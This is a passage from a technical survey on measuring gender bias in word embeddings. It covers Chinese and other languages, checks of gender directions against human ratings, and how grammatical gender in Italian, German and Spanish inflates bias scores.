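Subtracting 哥哥 (older brother) from 姐姐 (older sister) gives (2, 0), a difference in gender alone. Subtracting 哥哥 from 妹妹 (younger sister) gives (2, −2), which points towards "young" as much as towards "female". A gender-neutral word for a young person, with the vector (0, −0.5), scores 0 on the first direction but 0.35 on the second, where it wrongly appears female.

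Guilbeault and Desikan use matched pairs for siblings (哥哥–姐姐) and grandparents (爷爷–奶奶). For "uncle–aunt" they use 叔叔–阿姨, which match as the words children use for adults in general but not as relatives, because 叔叔 is a father's younger brother and 阿姨 is usually a mother's sister. Chen, Mahoney and colleagues considered adding siblings and grandparents to their list but left them out, noting that Arabic and Wolof also have separate words for older and younger siblings.

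### The seven pairs of the nine-language study

Chen, Mahoney and colleagues wanted one list that worked in all nine languages, so they started with the ten pairs used by Bolukbasi and colleagues and removed six. The last column of the table, which is not from their study, shows whether the same problem arises in Chinese.

| Removed pair | Reason for removing it | Same problem in Chinese? |
|---|---|---|
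| she–he | One word for both in languages such as Farsi, Urdu and Wolof; German "sie" also means "they" and "you" | No, 她 and 他 differ in writing |
| her–his | In French and Spanish the form follows the thing owned, not the owner | No, but 她的 and 他的 only add 的 to the pronouns |
| herself–himself | One word for both in several languages | No, but 她自己 and 他自己 only add 自己 (self) to the pronouns |
| gal–guy | No translation in Urdu or Arabic | Yes, there is no close equivalent |
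| Mary–John | No obvious "typical" names in other languages | Yes |
| female–male | Noun or adjective in many languages | Yes, 女性 and 男性 can be either |

They kept woman–man (女人–男人), daughter–son (女儿–儿子), mother–father (母亲–父亲) and girl–boy (女孩–男孩), and added queen–king (女王–国王), wife–husband (妻子–丈夫) and madam–sir (女士–男士).

A list of word pairs shared across languages leaves out 她–他 ("she"–"he"), which is usable in Chinese, because Farsi has no equivalent. The shared list also isn't quite equal across languages. The translation table in the expanded report by Matthews and colleagues uses one Farsi word for both "daughter" and "girl" and another for both "son" and "boy", so Farsi has only six different pairs, one of which counts twice. The repeated pair produces two identical differences, which make the Farsi pairs look more consistent than they are.

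Chen, Mahoney and colleagues checked the new list by comparing it with the original on English Wikipedia, and cut the occupations from 327 to 32 at the same time. A t-test showed no significant difference in the bias scores, which they call encouraging. However, this result provides little evidence about other languages, and two lists can give similar overall scores but different scores for individual words.

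In most of the nine languages, the defining words fell on the expected side, male or female. Chinese was the main exception. Its first principal component was barely larger than its second, the smallest gap of any of the languages, and words such as "father" and "son" fell on the female side.

### Why "father" may have come out female

Chen, Mahoney and colleagues blame the weak first component and suggest adding pairs. Principal component analysis can indeed produce this result, because it ignores signs. It looks for the unit vector g that makes

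Σ (d · g)²

as large as possible, where d runs over the differences within the pairs, female minus male. Squaring treats a large negative product like a large positive one, so nothing forces all the pairs to point the same way. The next example uses invented numbers again, with the first number standing for gender and the second for something else that varies between the pairs.

| Pair | Difference | Projection on the first component | Projection on the average difference |
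|---|---|---|---|
| woman–man | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| queen–king | (0.7, 1.1) | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| mother–father | (0.7, −1.1) | −1.1 | 0.7 |

The first component is (0, 1), which accounts for 55% of the variation. The second is (1, 0), which accounts for the other 45% and represents gender in this example. A researcher who looks only at the first component therefore concludes that "father" is more female than "mother". Averaging the three differences keeps their signs and gives (1, 0) after scaling, which puts every pair in the right order.

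But a female score for "father" doesn't prove that this happened, because the score depends on the word's own vector, not on how it differs from the vector for "mother". "Husband" scored female in all eight languages where it occurred. Chen, Mahoney and colleagues suspect that texts often mention husbands in relation to women, as in "her husband". The direction may still be sound if "wife" scores as more female than "husband".

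"Father", "son" and "husband" are all family words. If female words occur in family contexts more often than male ones, the gender direction will partly capture the difference between public and family life, and words for male relatives will lean female. Comparing the words within each pair, such as "father" and "mother", would show whether the direction had failed or only its zero point was misleading.

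There are several possible reasons for the weak first component in Chinese:

- **Too few pairs.** This can't be the whole explanation, because the other languages used the same list. Guilbeault and Desikan needed only five Chinese pairs for a direction that put all 18 of their test pairs in the right order.
- **Uneven pairs.** 女王 literally means "female king", as Fan notes. It refers to a queen who rules, while a king's wife is 王后, so it covers less than English "queen". When Guilbeault and Desikan used 国王–女王 alone, the male end was about monarchy, with words such as 酋长 (chieftain) and 继位 (succeed to the throne). The female end had 美女 (beautiful woman), 交友 (making friends) and 按摩 (massage). The difference between the two words therefore contains much more than gender.
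- **The corpus.** The study probably missed traditional spellings in Chinese Wikipedia, as its word counts suggest. That would affect 国王 (traditional 國王) but not 女王, so the vector for "king" would come from only part of the text. This could add variation unrelated to gender, though it doesn't obviously explain why "father" and "son" looked female.
- **Segmentation.** A segmenter can treat the two halves of a pair differently. Fan cites a study in which the search engine of the social network Weibo kept 女司机 (female driver) as one unit but split 男司机 (male driver) into two. This is a weaker explanation for 父亲 (father) and 儿子 (son), which are ordinary dictionary words.

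Uneven pairs and mixed scripts seem the most likely causes, but nobody has tested them on these vectors. A simple first test would be to convert the corpus to one script and then leave out the pair 女王–国王.

The later results show that the failure isn't a property of Chinese. Guilbeault and Desikan used different vectors, trained on web text as well as Wikipedia. They also ran a principal component analysis on ten pairs, after scaling the difference between the two words in each pair to the same length so that no pair could dominate. All ten differences pointed the same way along the first component.

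### Languages with one pronoun for everyone

Turkish has one word, "o", for both "he" and "she". Farsi has "u", Estonian has "tema" or its short form "ta", and Wolof also makes no distinction. Embeddings in these languages therefore have less evidence about gender to learn from. An English sentence about a nurse often contains "she", but the Turkish equivalent contains "o", so the nurse's sex is clear only if the text has a name or a word such as "woman".

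Nouns for relatives and roles are the obvious replacement. For Farsi, Guilbeault and Desikan used man–woman, boy–girl, father–mother, brother–sister and a pair of adjectives meaning "masculine" and "feminine". The resulting direction put 10 of 11 other pairs in the right order. However, the pair "amu" (uncle) and "amme" (aunt) did not work on its own. Its direction had everyday nouns such as "room" and "leaf" at the ends, possibly because children call any familiar man "amu".

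Even "man" and "woman" can be poor choices for representing gender. In Estonian, "mees" (man) forms part of many job titles, such as "jahimees" (hunter), while the words closest to "naine" (woman) are often about pregnancy and motherhood. The difference between the two words therefore reflects the contrast between concrete jobs and abstract states as well as gender.

First names can also stand for male and female. In *Investigating Gender Bias in Turkish Language Models*, Caglidil, Ostendorff and Rehm (2024) adapted English association tests into 37 Turkish tests. For career and family, they replaced names such as John and Amy with Turkish names such as Mustafa and Zeynep. A second version used group words such as "men" and "girls", and a third used only traditional or religious names. They tested seven contextual models rather than static embeddings, but the problem of choosing words is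 the same for both.

Models trained only on Turkish showed bias when the test used names but none when it used group words, while multilingual models showed more bias with group words than with names. If both lists simply stood for "male" and "female", their results should agree much more closely.

Names also carry information about age, religion and social background. In most tests where a model showed significant bias, the measured bias was stronger with traditional names. In one test of whether engineers seem competent, the effect size rose from 0.42 to 0.50. Caglidil and colleagues expected this because they thought traditional names would have stronger gender associations. But the result could mean that the test also measures attitudes to religious or older people.

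They didn't check whether the names were frequent enough in the training text. They raise this problem themselves when discussing a comparison of Turkish and Kurdish names, in which almost no model showed significant bias. The training text may have contained too few Kurdish names for the models to learn any association. Researchers who use names to measure bias in Turkish should therefore first count how often the names appear in the training text, then repeat the test with group words to see whether the result depends on the names.

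### Checks before trusting a direction

A single pair of gendered words is unreliable even in English. In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) scored 320 occupations with each of Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten pairs. Only about a quarter leaned toward the same gender with all ten. By one measure, "surgeon" leaned male with she–he but female with woman–man.

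Bolukbasi and colleagues had reported that their pairs predicted the gender of words chosen by crowd workers with roughly 80–90% accuracy. The two findings are compatible, because the crowd workers supplied words with clear gender associations, while many occupations score so close to zero that their sign changes easily.

Using several gender pairs helps, but the choice of pairs can still greatly change the result. Antoniak and Mimno found this effect when they compared 178 pairs from earlier work, according to *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021).

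One check is how much of the variance the first component explains. If ten differences had equal length and nothing in common, each component would explain 10%, so a much higher figure suggests a shared direction. Random word pairs give a more realistic baseline. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) found that, in an English language model, the first component stood out clearly for gender pairs but not for ten pairs of random words.

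A first component that explains much of the variance does not prove that the word pairs capture gender. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022) found that shuffled word pairs sometimes gave a first component that explained more variance than the one from properly matched pairs. A researcher should also check that every pair points the same way along the component.

A second check uses held-out pairs of male and female words, which were not used to build the direction. The male word in each pair should score as more male than its partner. A third check drops one defining pair at a time and repeats the whole analysis. The table shows all three checks for the four languages that Guilbeault and Desikan studied in most detail. The correlations are between how male a word is and how concrete it is.

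| Language | Variance explained by first component (ten pairs) | Held-out pairs in the right order | Correlation with five pairs | Range after dropping one pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 43% | 27 of 27 | −0.268 | −0.148 to −0.339 |
| Estonian | 34% | 20 of 20 | −0.124 | −0.052 to −0.165 |
| Chinese | 29% | 18 of 18 | −0.111 | −0.040 to −0.168 |
| Farsi | 26% | 10 of 11 | −0.194 | −0.170 to −0.188 |

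The checks rank the languages differently. Farsi has the lowest explained variance and the only wrongly ordered pair, but its result changes least when a pair is left out. In Chinese, the correlation stays negative whichever pair is left out, so its sign looks reliable, but its size varies by a factor of four. It is weakest without 父亲–母亲 (father–mother) and strongest without 男性–女性 (male–female).

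Researchers should always read the words at the two ends of a direction. These words show why 男性–女性 has the effect it does. The next table lists some of them for directions that Guilbeault and Desikan built from single Chinese pairs.

| Pair | Among the most female words | Among the most male words |
|---|---|---|
| 男人–女人 (man–woman) | woman, beautiful woman, young married woman | man, secret signal, pray |
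| 男性–女性 (male–female) | female, village girl, art | premature ejaculation, male, testicle |
| 先生–女士 (Mr–Ms) | gentleman, lady, girl | late teacher, write books, is not |
| 爷爷–奶奶 (grandfather–grandmother) | turntable, embezzle, secret signal | grandfather, father, they |

男性 (male) is common in medical writing, so a gender direction built with it has many medical terms at the male end. 先生 (Mr) can also mean "teacher" or "master", so a direction built with it has scholarly words at the male end, and it places 男士 (gentleman) at the female end. Averaging several word pairs reduces these effects because each pair has a different flaw.

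The five-pair Chinese direction ordered all 18 held-out pairs correctly, yet its most male words include 运气 (luck) and 数值 (numerical value). Guilbeault and Desikan see these words as evidence that Chinese text associates men with abstract ideas, but the direction could also still contain something other than gender. Testing on held-out pairs can't distinguish between these explanations, because it only covers words whose gender is already known.

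## Scoring Chinese words and checking the scores against people

Held-out pairs only test words whose gender nobody disputes. Bias studies are mostly about other words, such as "stubborn" or "nurse", and the obvious way to check their scores is to compare them with people's judgments. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this for English occupations and found a rank correlation of 0.51. Jiao and Luo did something similar for Chinese adjectives.

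### 466 adjectives and the people who rated them

The human ratings come from AGSS (Adjectives List with Gendered Skewness and Sentiment), which Zhu and Liu (2020) introduced in *Great Males and Stubborn Females*. They collected 1,986 adjectives from two dictionaries and asked six people trained in linguistics which ones can describe a person. All six agreed that 556 can, and 466 of those also appear in a lexicon of emotional words. Volunteers then rated each adjective from 1 (describes almost only women) through 3 (describes both equally) to 5 (describes almost only men).

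Zhu and Liu report 115 questionnaires, of which they kept 108, from 48 men and 60 women. They excluded people who failed two test questions or finished in under ten minutes. Jiao and Luo give the number of raters as 116. The average rating was 3.11, slightly on the male side, and men's and women's averages were almost identical. In all, 304 adjectives have a male rating, 153 have a female one and 9 are exactly neutral. The most male words include 魁梧 (burly) and 英俊 (handsome), and the most female include 妩媚 (charming) and 贤惠 (virtuous, said of a wife).

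Jiao and Luo trained two sets of vectors on the Sogou news corpus with the same settings, one using CBOW and the other using CWE, which adds character vectors. An adjective's gender score is the dot product of its vector with the difference between the vectors for 他 (he) and 她 (she), taken as he minus she. A positive score therefore means male, as a high rating does in AGSS. The table gives the correlations between the scores and the ratings.

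| Adjectives | Number | CBOW | CWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 466 | 0.489 | 0.503 |
| Rated female (below 3) | 153 | 0.673 | 0.628 |
| Rated male (above 3) | 304 | 0.036 | 0.020 |

The overall figure is close to the English one, but it combines two different results. The vectors order the adjectives that people associate with women fairly well, but hardly order those that people associate with men at all. For the 304 words associated with men, the 95% confidence interval for the CBOW figure runs from about −0.08 to 0.15, so even a moderate correlation is unlikely.

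Part of the female result may reflect definitions instead of stereotypes. Dictionaries define 贤惠 as a quality of women, so a female score for it is no more a sign of bias than a female score for "mother". Jiao and Luo don't separate such adjectives from the rest. Recomputing the 0.673 without them would show how well the result holds for adjectives that could describe anyone.

### Why the male ratings don't match

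Jiao and Luo think usage has changed faster than opinion. They suggest that online news now applies adjectives once associated with men to both sexes, while people still answer according to an older impression. They cite Zhu and Liu's finding that the adjectives in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, became more neutral between 1946 and 2018.

That finding doesn't show what Jiao and Luo need. Zhu and Liu gave each adjective its present-day rating in every year, then averaged the ratings of the 256 adjectives, out of 466, that occurred in the newspaper, weighted by how often it used each one. Suppose 伟大 (great) has a rating of 4 and 友好 (friendly) has one of 2.8. If a newspaper uses them 90 and 10 times in one year and 50 times each in a later one, the average falls from 3.88 to 3.4, although neither word's associations have changed. The newspaper's index peaked around the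 Cultural Revolution, when 伟大 was extremely common. So the trend shows that the newspaper changed which adjectives it used, and it would look the same if every male adjective had stayed as male as before.

Zhu and Liu's questionnaire offers slightly better support. Raters under 30 averaged 3.08 and older raters 3.14, as one would expect if younger people had noticed a change. But a difference of 0.06 on a five-point scale is too small to explain why a correlation disappears. A direct test would be to train vectors on news from different decades and check whether the male-rated adjectives move towards neutral over time.

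Jiao and Luo also note that most ratings lie between 2.5 and 3.5, and suggest that people may understate their views when asked. Understatement alone can't lower a correlation, because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the numbers. If every rater halved each rating's distance from 3, the correlation would be exactly the same. A narrow range lowers the correlation only if random error is large compared with the real differences between words. The ratings have a standard deviation of 0.87, so with 108 raters the average for a typical word should have a standard error of about 0.08.

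Cutting the list at 3 narrows the range within each half, which normally weakens a correlation. If the male half had half the spread of the whole list, the overall correlation of 0.49 should fall to about 0.27 within it, but the observed correlation is 0.036. The female half also has a narrower range, yet its correlation is higher than the overall one.

The general use of 他 explains the difference between the halves better. It makes 他 the less reliable end of the direction, so the direction should order female adjectives well and male ones badly. Jiao and Luo's averages fit this. Most of the 466 scores are male, but the mean is slightly female for both models (−0.020 and −0.029), so the average female score must be at least 1.5 times as large as the average male score with CBOW and at least twice as large with CWE.

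However, replacing the pronouns might not solve the problem. Guilbeault and Desikan's five-pair direction has no pronouns, yet it is similarly imbalanced, with words for women at one end and mostly abstract words at the other. English shows a related pattern. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* (2022) compared 538 traits that commonly describe people, such as "extroverted", with lists of words for women and men. The traits were slightly closer to the words for men (d = 0.286). Writers may treat men as the default person, in which case the imbalance could appear whichever words the researcher uses for "male".

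Another possibility is that embeddings group words by topic. Readers see 英俊 (handsome) as strongly male, but it appears in descriptions of people's looks, with many of the same words as 漂亮 (pretty). If news describes women's looks more often than men's, 英俊 could end up near the female side. This would fit Jiao and Luo's observation that some adjectives people reserve for men had female scores. Nobody seems to have tested this, though it would be easy to compare adjectives about appearance with adjectives about character.

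Of these explanations, the treatment of men as the default fits the results best, because it predicts a failure only on the male side. Rerunning the correlations with a direction made from nouns would show how much of the failure is specific to 他.

### Counts that contradict each other

Jiao and Luo also write that only a third of the 304 male-rated adjectives lean male in the vectors, and that the others lean female. This can't be true if their other figures are right. A third of 304 is about 101, so even if all 162 remaining adjectives leaned male, the total would be about 263. But they count 283 male scores with CBOW and 316 with CWE.

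Those counts imply that at least 121 of the male-rated adjectives (40%) lean male with CBOW and at least 154 (51%) with CWE. The real shares are probably higher, because Jiao and Luo also report that most female-rated adjectives lean female, which would raise the minimums to 65% and 76%. "One third" and "two thirds" may have been swapped in the text, or the counts may be wrong.

This mistake doesn't affect the correlations, which don't depend on where zero lies, but it does affect how to interpret them. If the counts are right, the vectors put most male-rated adjectives on the male side and fail only to show which are more male than others. That is a much smaller disagreement with public opinion than the one Jiao and Luo describe, in which most of these adjectives are on the female side.

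### Does CWE do better than CBOW?

CWE's overall correlation is 0.014 higher than CBOW's, and Jiao and Luo suggest that information about characters may help a model capture what people think. But with only 466 words, the 95% intervals largely overlap, at about 0.42 to 0.56 for CBOW and 0.43 to 0.57 for CWE.

The two models' intervals can overlap even if the gap between them is significant, because both models scored the same adjectives and share much of their error. Testing the gap also requires the correlation between the two models' scores, which Jiao and Luo don't report. By the usual formula, that correlation would have to be about 0.985 for a gap of 0.014 to be significant at the 5% level. The models gave opposite signs to at least 33 adjectives, so their scores are unlikely to be that highly correlated.

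Among female-rated adjectives, CBOW is ahead by 0.045, and a correlation of about 0.93 between the models would be enough, which is possible. CBOW's lead is surprising because several of the most female adjectives share characters, such as 娇 in 娇媚 and 娇羞 or 媚 in 妩媚 and 柔媚, which should have given CWE an advantage. But Jiao and Luo report one set of vectors per method and trained the two with different software, so either difference could come from the software or from chance in training. Their results give no good reason to prefer one method for measuring gender.

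### Verbs, adjectives and Baidu's encyclopedia

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Gender Bias in Social Perception and Judgement*, scored far more words and asked whether whole categories of words lean male or female. They used ready-made skip-gram vectors trained on 745 million words from Baidu's encyclopedia. After removing outliers, they had 12,251 words with labels for part of speech, sentiment, emotion and topic.

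For each word, the researchers computed its average cosine similarity to a list of male words, S(m), and to a matching list of female words, S(f). The lists contain relatives, pronouns and nouns such as 男人 and 女人 (man and woman). The text puts the number of pairs at 14, but the table lists 18, so nobody can repeat the calculation exactly without asking which is right. Half of the 18 pairs are words for relatives, and two of those pairs include 姥爷 and 外公, the northern and southern words for a mother's father.

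The score is a ratio:

R(w) = [S(m) of w / sum of S(m) over all words] / [S(f) of w / sum of S(f) over all words].

R is a ratio of shares, although Li and colleagues call it an odds ratio. An odds ratio compares odds, and the odds are a share divided by one minus that share. With thousands of words, each share is tiny, so the two ratios would be almost equal. Li and colleagues then rescaled the results to run from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

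The most male words included 所向披靡 (invincible) and 死守 (defend to the death), and the most female included 盛开 (bloom) and 天仙 (fairy). On average, verbs (0.022) scored as more male than nouns (0.003) and adjectives (−0.064), and negative words (0.034) as more male than positive words (−0.017). Among emotions, disgust (0.030) and anger (0.025) were the most male and happiness (−0.130) was the most female. Li and colleagues conclude that Chinese society judges men by their actions and women by their appearance.

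The differences between parts of speech are significant at p < 0.001, but they could still be small, because with enough words even a trivial difference gives a small p-value. With 2,514 verbs and 3,586 adjectives, a gap of 0.09 standard deviations is enough to reach p < 0.001.

The gap between verbs and adjectives is 0.086 on a scale 2 units wide. Li and colleagues don't give standard deviations in the text, but they kept only words within three standard deviations of the mean, and those words span the full 2 units. One standard deviation before trimming was therefore at least a third of a unit, so the gap is at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. If verbs and adjectives each have roughly that spread, a random verb would score as more male than a random adjective at most about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

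A small average difference can still be real. Guilbeault and Desikan used a different scoring method and found that verbs lean more male than nouns in English too. The AGSS ratings also agree with the result for sentiment, since people gave negative adjectives an average of 3.22 and positive ones 3.07. The team doesn't report comparing its scores with these ratings word by word, though it could easily have done so, because two of its members had built AGSS and the AGSS adjectives come from the same emotion lexicon as the team's labels.

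Li and colleagues' interpretation is weaker than their numbers because it treats verbs as words for actions, and nouns and adjectives as words for appearance. Many adjectives, such as 聪明 (clever), don't describe appearance, and the word scored as most female, 盛开 (to be in full bloom), is a verb.

### When a ratio of cosines misleads

Dividing one cosine by another causes problems when either is close to zero or negative. The next table has four invented words, all closer to the male list than to the female one. In this example, the two sums in the formula are equal, so R is S(m) divided by S(f), and a value above 1 counts as male.

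| Word | S(m) | S(f) | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 6 |
| C | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.03 | −2 |
| D | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

A and B have the same difference, but B scores as far more male because it has little to do with people of either sex. C and D are wrongly scored as female. Removing outliers would probably exclude B and might exclude C, but D could remain because its value is not unusual.

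Li and colleagues don't report the range of their similarities, so we don't know how often this happened in the Baidu vectors. Some of their most extreme words may have the same problem as B. The five most female include a verb for blooming, a word for the moon and one for twin lotus flowers, none of which should be very close to words such as "dad" and "aunt". These three words have feminine associations in Chinese, so a female score may be right, but the ratio could be exaggerating it.

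The rescaling is also a problem. The top word scores exactly 1 and the bottom word exactly −1, which suggests that Li and colleagues stretched the results to fit that range. Zero would then be the midpoint between the extremes, which may not be neutral. If R ran from 0.80 to 1.30, for example, a neutral word with R = 1 would score −0.2. Groups can still be compared with each other, but the verbs' score of 0.022 doesn't show that they are on the male side. Subtracting S(f) from S(m) would avoid both problems. WEAT uses this difference as its association score, and a score of zero means that a word is equally similar to the two lists.

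### More ratings from Chinese speakers

AGSS covers only adjectives, while most bias tests are about occupations. *Norms on the Gender Perception of Role Nouns* (Gabriel, Kim and colleagues, 2023) provides ratings for 420 roles, including many jobs. Eighty psychology students at a university in Shandong estimated the share of women in these roles. Each student rated half the list, so each role has about 40 ratings. Half the students saw a scale with women on the left, and half saw one with men on the left. The average ratings from the two versions correlated at 0.95. The ratings also correlated at 0.83 with those of Finnish students and at 0.80 with those of Russian students.

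The data are public and would suit a test of occupation scores, but the raters were young, and 61 of the 80 were women. They were also asked a factual question, and Gabriel and colleagues cite research showing that people in Britain estimate the shares of men and women in different jobs fairly accurately. If word vectors agree with these ratings, both may simply reflect who does which job.

Word scores can also be checked against employment data. *Occupational gender segregation and gendered language in a language without gender* (2021) measures how unevenly Chinese texts add gendered markers to occupations and uses this to predict how segregated the occupations are by gender. A word score that matches people's ratings but not the actual shares of men and women in each occupation would be better evidence of a stereotype than one that matches both.

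AGSS and the role nouns together contain fewer than 900 words, while *The Glasgow Norms* (2018) provide gender ratings for 5,500 English words. *A large dataset of semantic ratings and its computational extension* (2023) uses word2vec and a language model to estimate ratings of other kinds of meaning for words that nobody has rated. The Chinese lists could be extended in the same way, but the estimates couldn't be used to check word vectors because they would be derived from word vectors.

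New ratings should also record who the raters are. *Stereotypically thinking* (2024), on Polish and English nouns, found that people's gender-role identity affected how feminine they considered stereotypically feminine words.

### A procedure for checking scores

The researcher first chooses ratings that fit the words in the test and sets aside words with gender in their definition. The researcher then splits the remaining rated words at random into two halves, using one to choose the gender direction, scoring rule and training settings, and only the other to calculate the reported result. Without this split, someone who tries ten directions and keeps the best will report a correlation that is partly luck. With half of AGSS, a correlation of 0.5 would have a confidence interval of about 0.40 to 0.59, which is precise enough to show that the scores are related to people's ratings but not to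 rank similar methods. The researcher should report results separately for words rated male and words rated female, including how many words the scores place on the correct side and how well the scores order them.

The researcher should next check the direction itself on held-out pairs such as 新郎–新娘 (bridegroom–bride). A test on groups of words should also be run on random lists. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) gives an example in which randomly generated distances produced a low p-value and an unusual WEAT effect size, although a closer look at the individual words gave no clear reason to suspect bias.

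Researchers should then repeat the training, because word2vec starts from random numbers and gives slightly different vectors each time. *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* reports 32 English training runs for each combination of corpus and method. Most gender scores were fairly consistent between runs. Few words had unreliable scores, but such words were about ten times as common in the full vocabulary as among frequent words. The choice of scoring rule mattered more, since three popular rules often gave conflicting scores for the same word. Researchers should also keep the number of dimensions fixed, because Rai (2023), in *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings*, found that changing it altered the measured bias in English, with no consistent pattern.

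Repeated runs matter most for small corpora. *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents* (2023) describes a check for old newspapers, which trains the vectors five times and measures how far each word's 20 nearest neighbours stay the same. Recent Chinese work could use it, such as *Increasingly separate spheres?*, in which Wang and Zhang (2026) trained separate vectors for each year of the *People's Daily* from 1990 to 2023, on an average of about 3 million words per year. The similarity between words for women and words for public roles fell from 0.81 in the early 1990s to 0.48 in 2015–2019, while for domestic roles it fell only from 0.87 to 0.80. A second set of keywords gave a similar pattern, but Wang and Zhang report no comparison with human ratings or with words for men. If men's similarity to public roles fell as much, the change would be in how the newspaper writes about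 work rather than how it writes about women.

The last step is to repeat the scoring on a second corpus. *CORGI-PM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) treats AGSS as the standard for comparing Chinese models. It also scores adjectives using vectors from the *People's Daily*, literature, the social network Weibo, the question-and-answer site Zhihu and a mixed collection, subtracting 他 from 她 so that a positive score means female. The paper concludes that the vectors from the *People's Daily* and literature contain noticeable gender bias, but it presents the correlations only as coloured grids and doesn't separate male-rated from female-rated adjectives. Separating them would show whether the missing correlation for male adjectives is peculiar to Sogou's news or common to written Chinese.

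## Languages with grammatical gender: separating grammar from stereotype

In Italian, "zuppa" (soup) is a feminine noun, so its articles and adjectives take feminine forms, and this alone can give it a female gender score. Anyone who measures stereotypes in Italian, Spanish or German has to find out how much of a word's score comes from grammar.

### How soup comes out female

Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019), in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, use two Italian nouns with similar meanings to explain the problem: "viaggio" (journey, masculine) and "gita" (trip, feminine). The adjective "long" is "lungo" with "viaggio" and "lunga" with "gita". Word2vec treats "lungo" and "lunga" as unrelated words, so the two nouns have different neighbours even when writers describe them the same way.

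Italian uses the same feminine forms with words for women and with feminine nouns for things. "Lei è arrivata" means "she has arrived", and "la zuppa è arrivata" means "the soup has arrived". Because "lei" and "zuppa" share neighbouring words such as "arrivata", training moves their vectors closer together.

Gonen and colleagues scored Italian words on the difference between "lui" (he) and "lei" (she), so a positive score means a word leans male. "Secolo" (century, masculine) scored 0.073 and "zuppa" (soup, feminine) scored −0.079. In English vectors, also trained on Wikipedia, "manager" scored 0.06 and "nurse" −0.10. Scores from separately trained vectors are only roughly comparable, but "zuppa" leans female almost as much as "nurse", the standard English example of a stereotype.

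To measure the effect on more words, they used 529 pairs of nouns for things and abstract ideas, with translations into Italian and German. They compared the average cosine similarity of same-gender pairs with that of different-gender pairs, then did the same for the English versions of those pairs.

| Language of the pairs | Pairs with different genders | Pairs with the same gender | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
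| Italian | 0.385 | 0.442 | 0.057 |
| English versions, grouped by Italian gender | 0.415 | 0.424 | 0.009 |
| German | 0.415 | 0.491 | 0.076 |
| English versions, grouped by German gender | 0.403 | 0.446 | 0.043 |

The English rows are needed because nouns that share a gender may also be closer in meaning. *Quantifying the Semantic Core of Gender Systems* (2019) found a significant correlation between the meaning of nouns for things and their gender in 18 languages. Similarity in meaning explains little of the gap in Italian but more than half of it in German. The part of the gap that grammar adds is therefore 0.057 − 0.009 = 0.048 in Italian and 0.076 − 0.043 = 0.033 in German.

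### Grammar against career and family

This effect can look like a stereotype in a bias test. In *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020) used WEAT to compare the two. They trained ten CBOW embeddings per language on film and television subtitles. One test compared career and family words, and the other compared masculine and feminine nouns for objects whose names have opposite genders in German and Spanish. The sun is feminine in German (die Sonne) and masculine in Spanish (el sol), and the moon is the reverse. If the idea of the sun were itself more masculine, the word for it should lean male in both languages.

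The table shows the average WEAT statistic S, with the average p-value in brackets. A positive S means that career words or masculine nouns lie closer to male words. Dutch and English have no masculine–feminine result because they don't divide nouns that way (Dutch nouns are either common or neuter).

| Language | Career–family | Masculine–feminine nouns |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.61 (< 0.01) | – |
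| Dutch | 0.18 (0.03) | – |
| German | 1.53 (0.08) | 2.62 (< 0.01) |
| Spanish | 0.13 (> 0.3) | 2.38 (< 0.001) |

The effect size for grammar was 1.9 in both languages, close to the maximum of 2, so masculine and feminine nouns separated almost completely.

McCurdy and Serbetçi also made lists with five masculine and five feminine nouns for each topic. Among masculine nouns alone, the career–family difference disappeared (−0.03 in German and 0.01 in Spanish). Among feminine nouns it was 0.80 in German and 0.19 in Spanish, and only the German result was significant. A translated WEAT list should therefore have the same mix of genders on both sides. "Familie" (family) and "Hochzeit" (wedding) are feminine in German and "Beruf" (occupation) is masculine, so a list made without regard to gender could show a stereotype that comes mostly from the grammatical articles.

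These corpora were very small, at 2.6 to 2.9 million words per language, compared with the 463 million words of Italian that Gonen and colleagues had. Ten training runs average out the effect of the random starting numbers, but they don't add any text. In a small corpus, a noun has few informative neighbours, but nearly every use of it comes with an article, so the effect of grammar may look larger relative to that of the stereotype than it would in a bigger corpus. The shortage of text could also explain why Spanish showed no significant career–family effect. Grammar does affect the vectors, since the much larger Italian and German corpora show it too.

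### Changing the neighbours instead of the vectors

Hard debiasing, the obvious remedy, removed only a sixth of what grammar had added to the gap between same-gender and different-gender pairs of the Italian nouns. The method, from Bolukbasi and colleagues, sets a word's projection on the gender direction to zero. When Gonen and colleagues applied it, the gap fell from 0.057 to 0.049, though grammar had added 0.048. Gonen and Goldberg had found the same weakness in English.

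Gonen and colleagues then changed the text before training, simplifying only each word's neighbours. Lemmatizing everything would have removed the agreement endings, but it would also have merged "enfermera" with "enfermero" and deleted tense and number. Word2vec stores neighbours' vectors separately, so it can train on simplified neighbours and still learn a vector for every original form. In one version, they replaced each neighbour with its dictionary form. In the other, they put all neighbours into the same gender, so that the words for "journey" and "trip" both appeared with "lunga".

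| Treatment | Share of the grammar gap closed, Italian | Share closed, German |
|---|---|---|
| Hard debiasing | 16.67% | not reported |
| Dictionary forms for neighbours | 12.50%, or 68.75% after repairs by hand | 100% |
| One gender for all neighbours | 91.67% (feminine) | 48.48% (neuter) |

The best method differs between the languages because of details in the software that analyses word forms. The Italian program assigned different dictionary forms to "delle" and "dei", the feminine and masculine plural of "of the". These words are so common that the gender of most nouns was still visible after lemmatization. Gonen and colleagues corrected such words by hand, which accounts for the rise from 12.50% to 68.75%.

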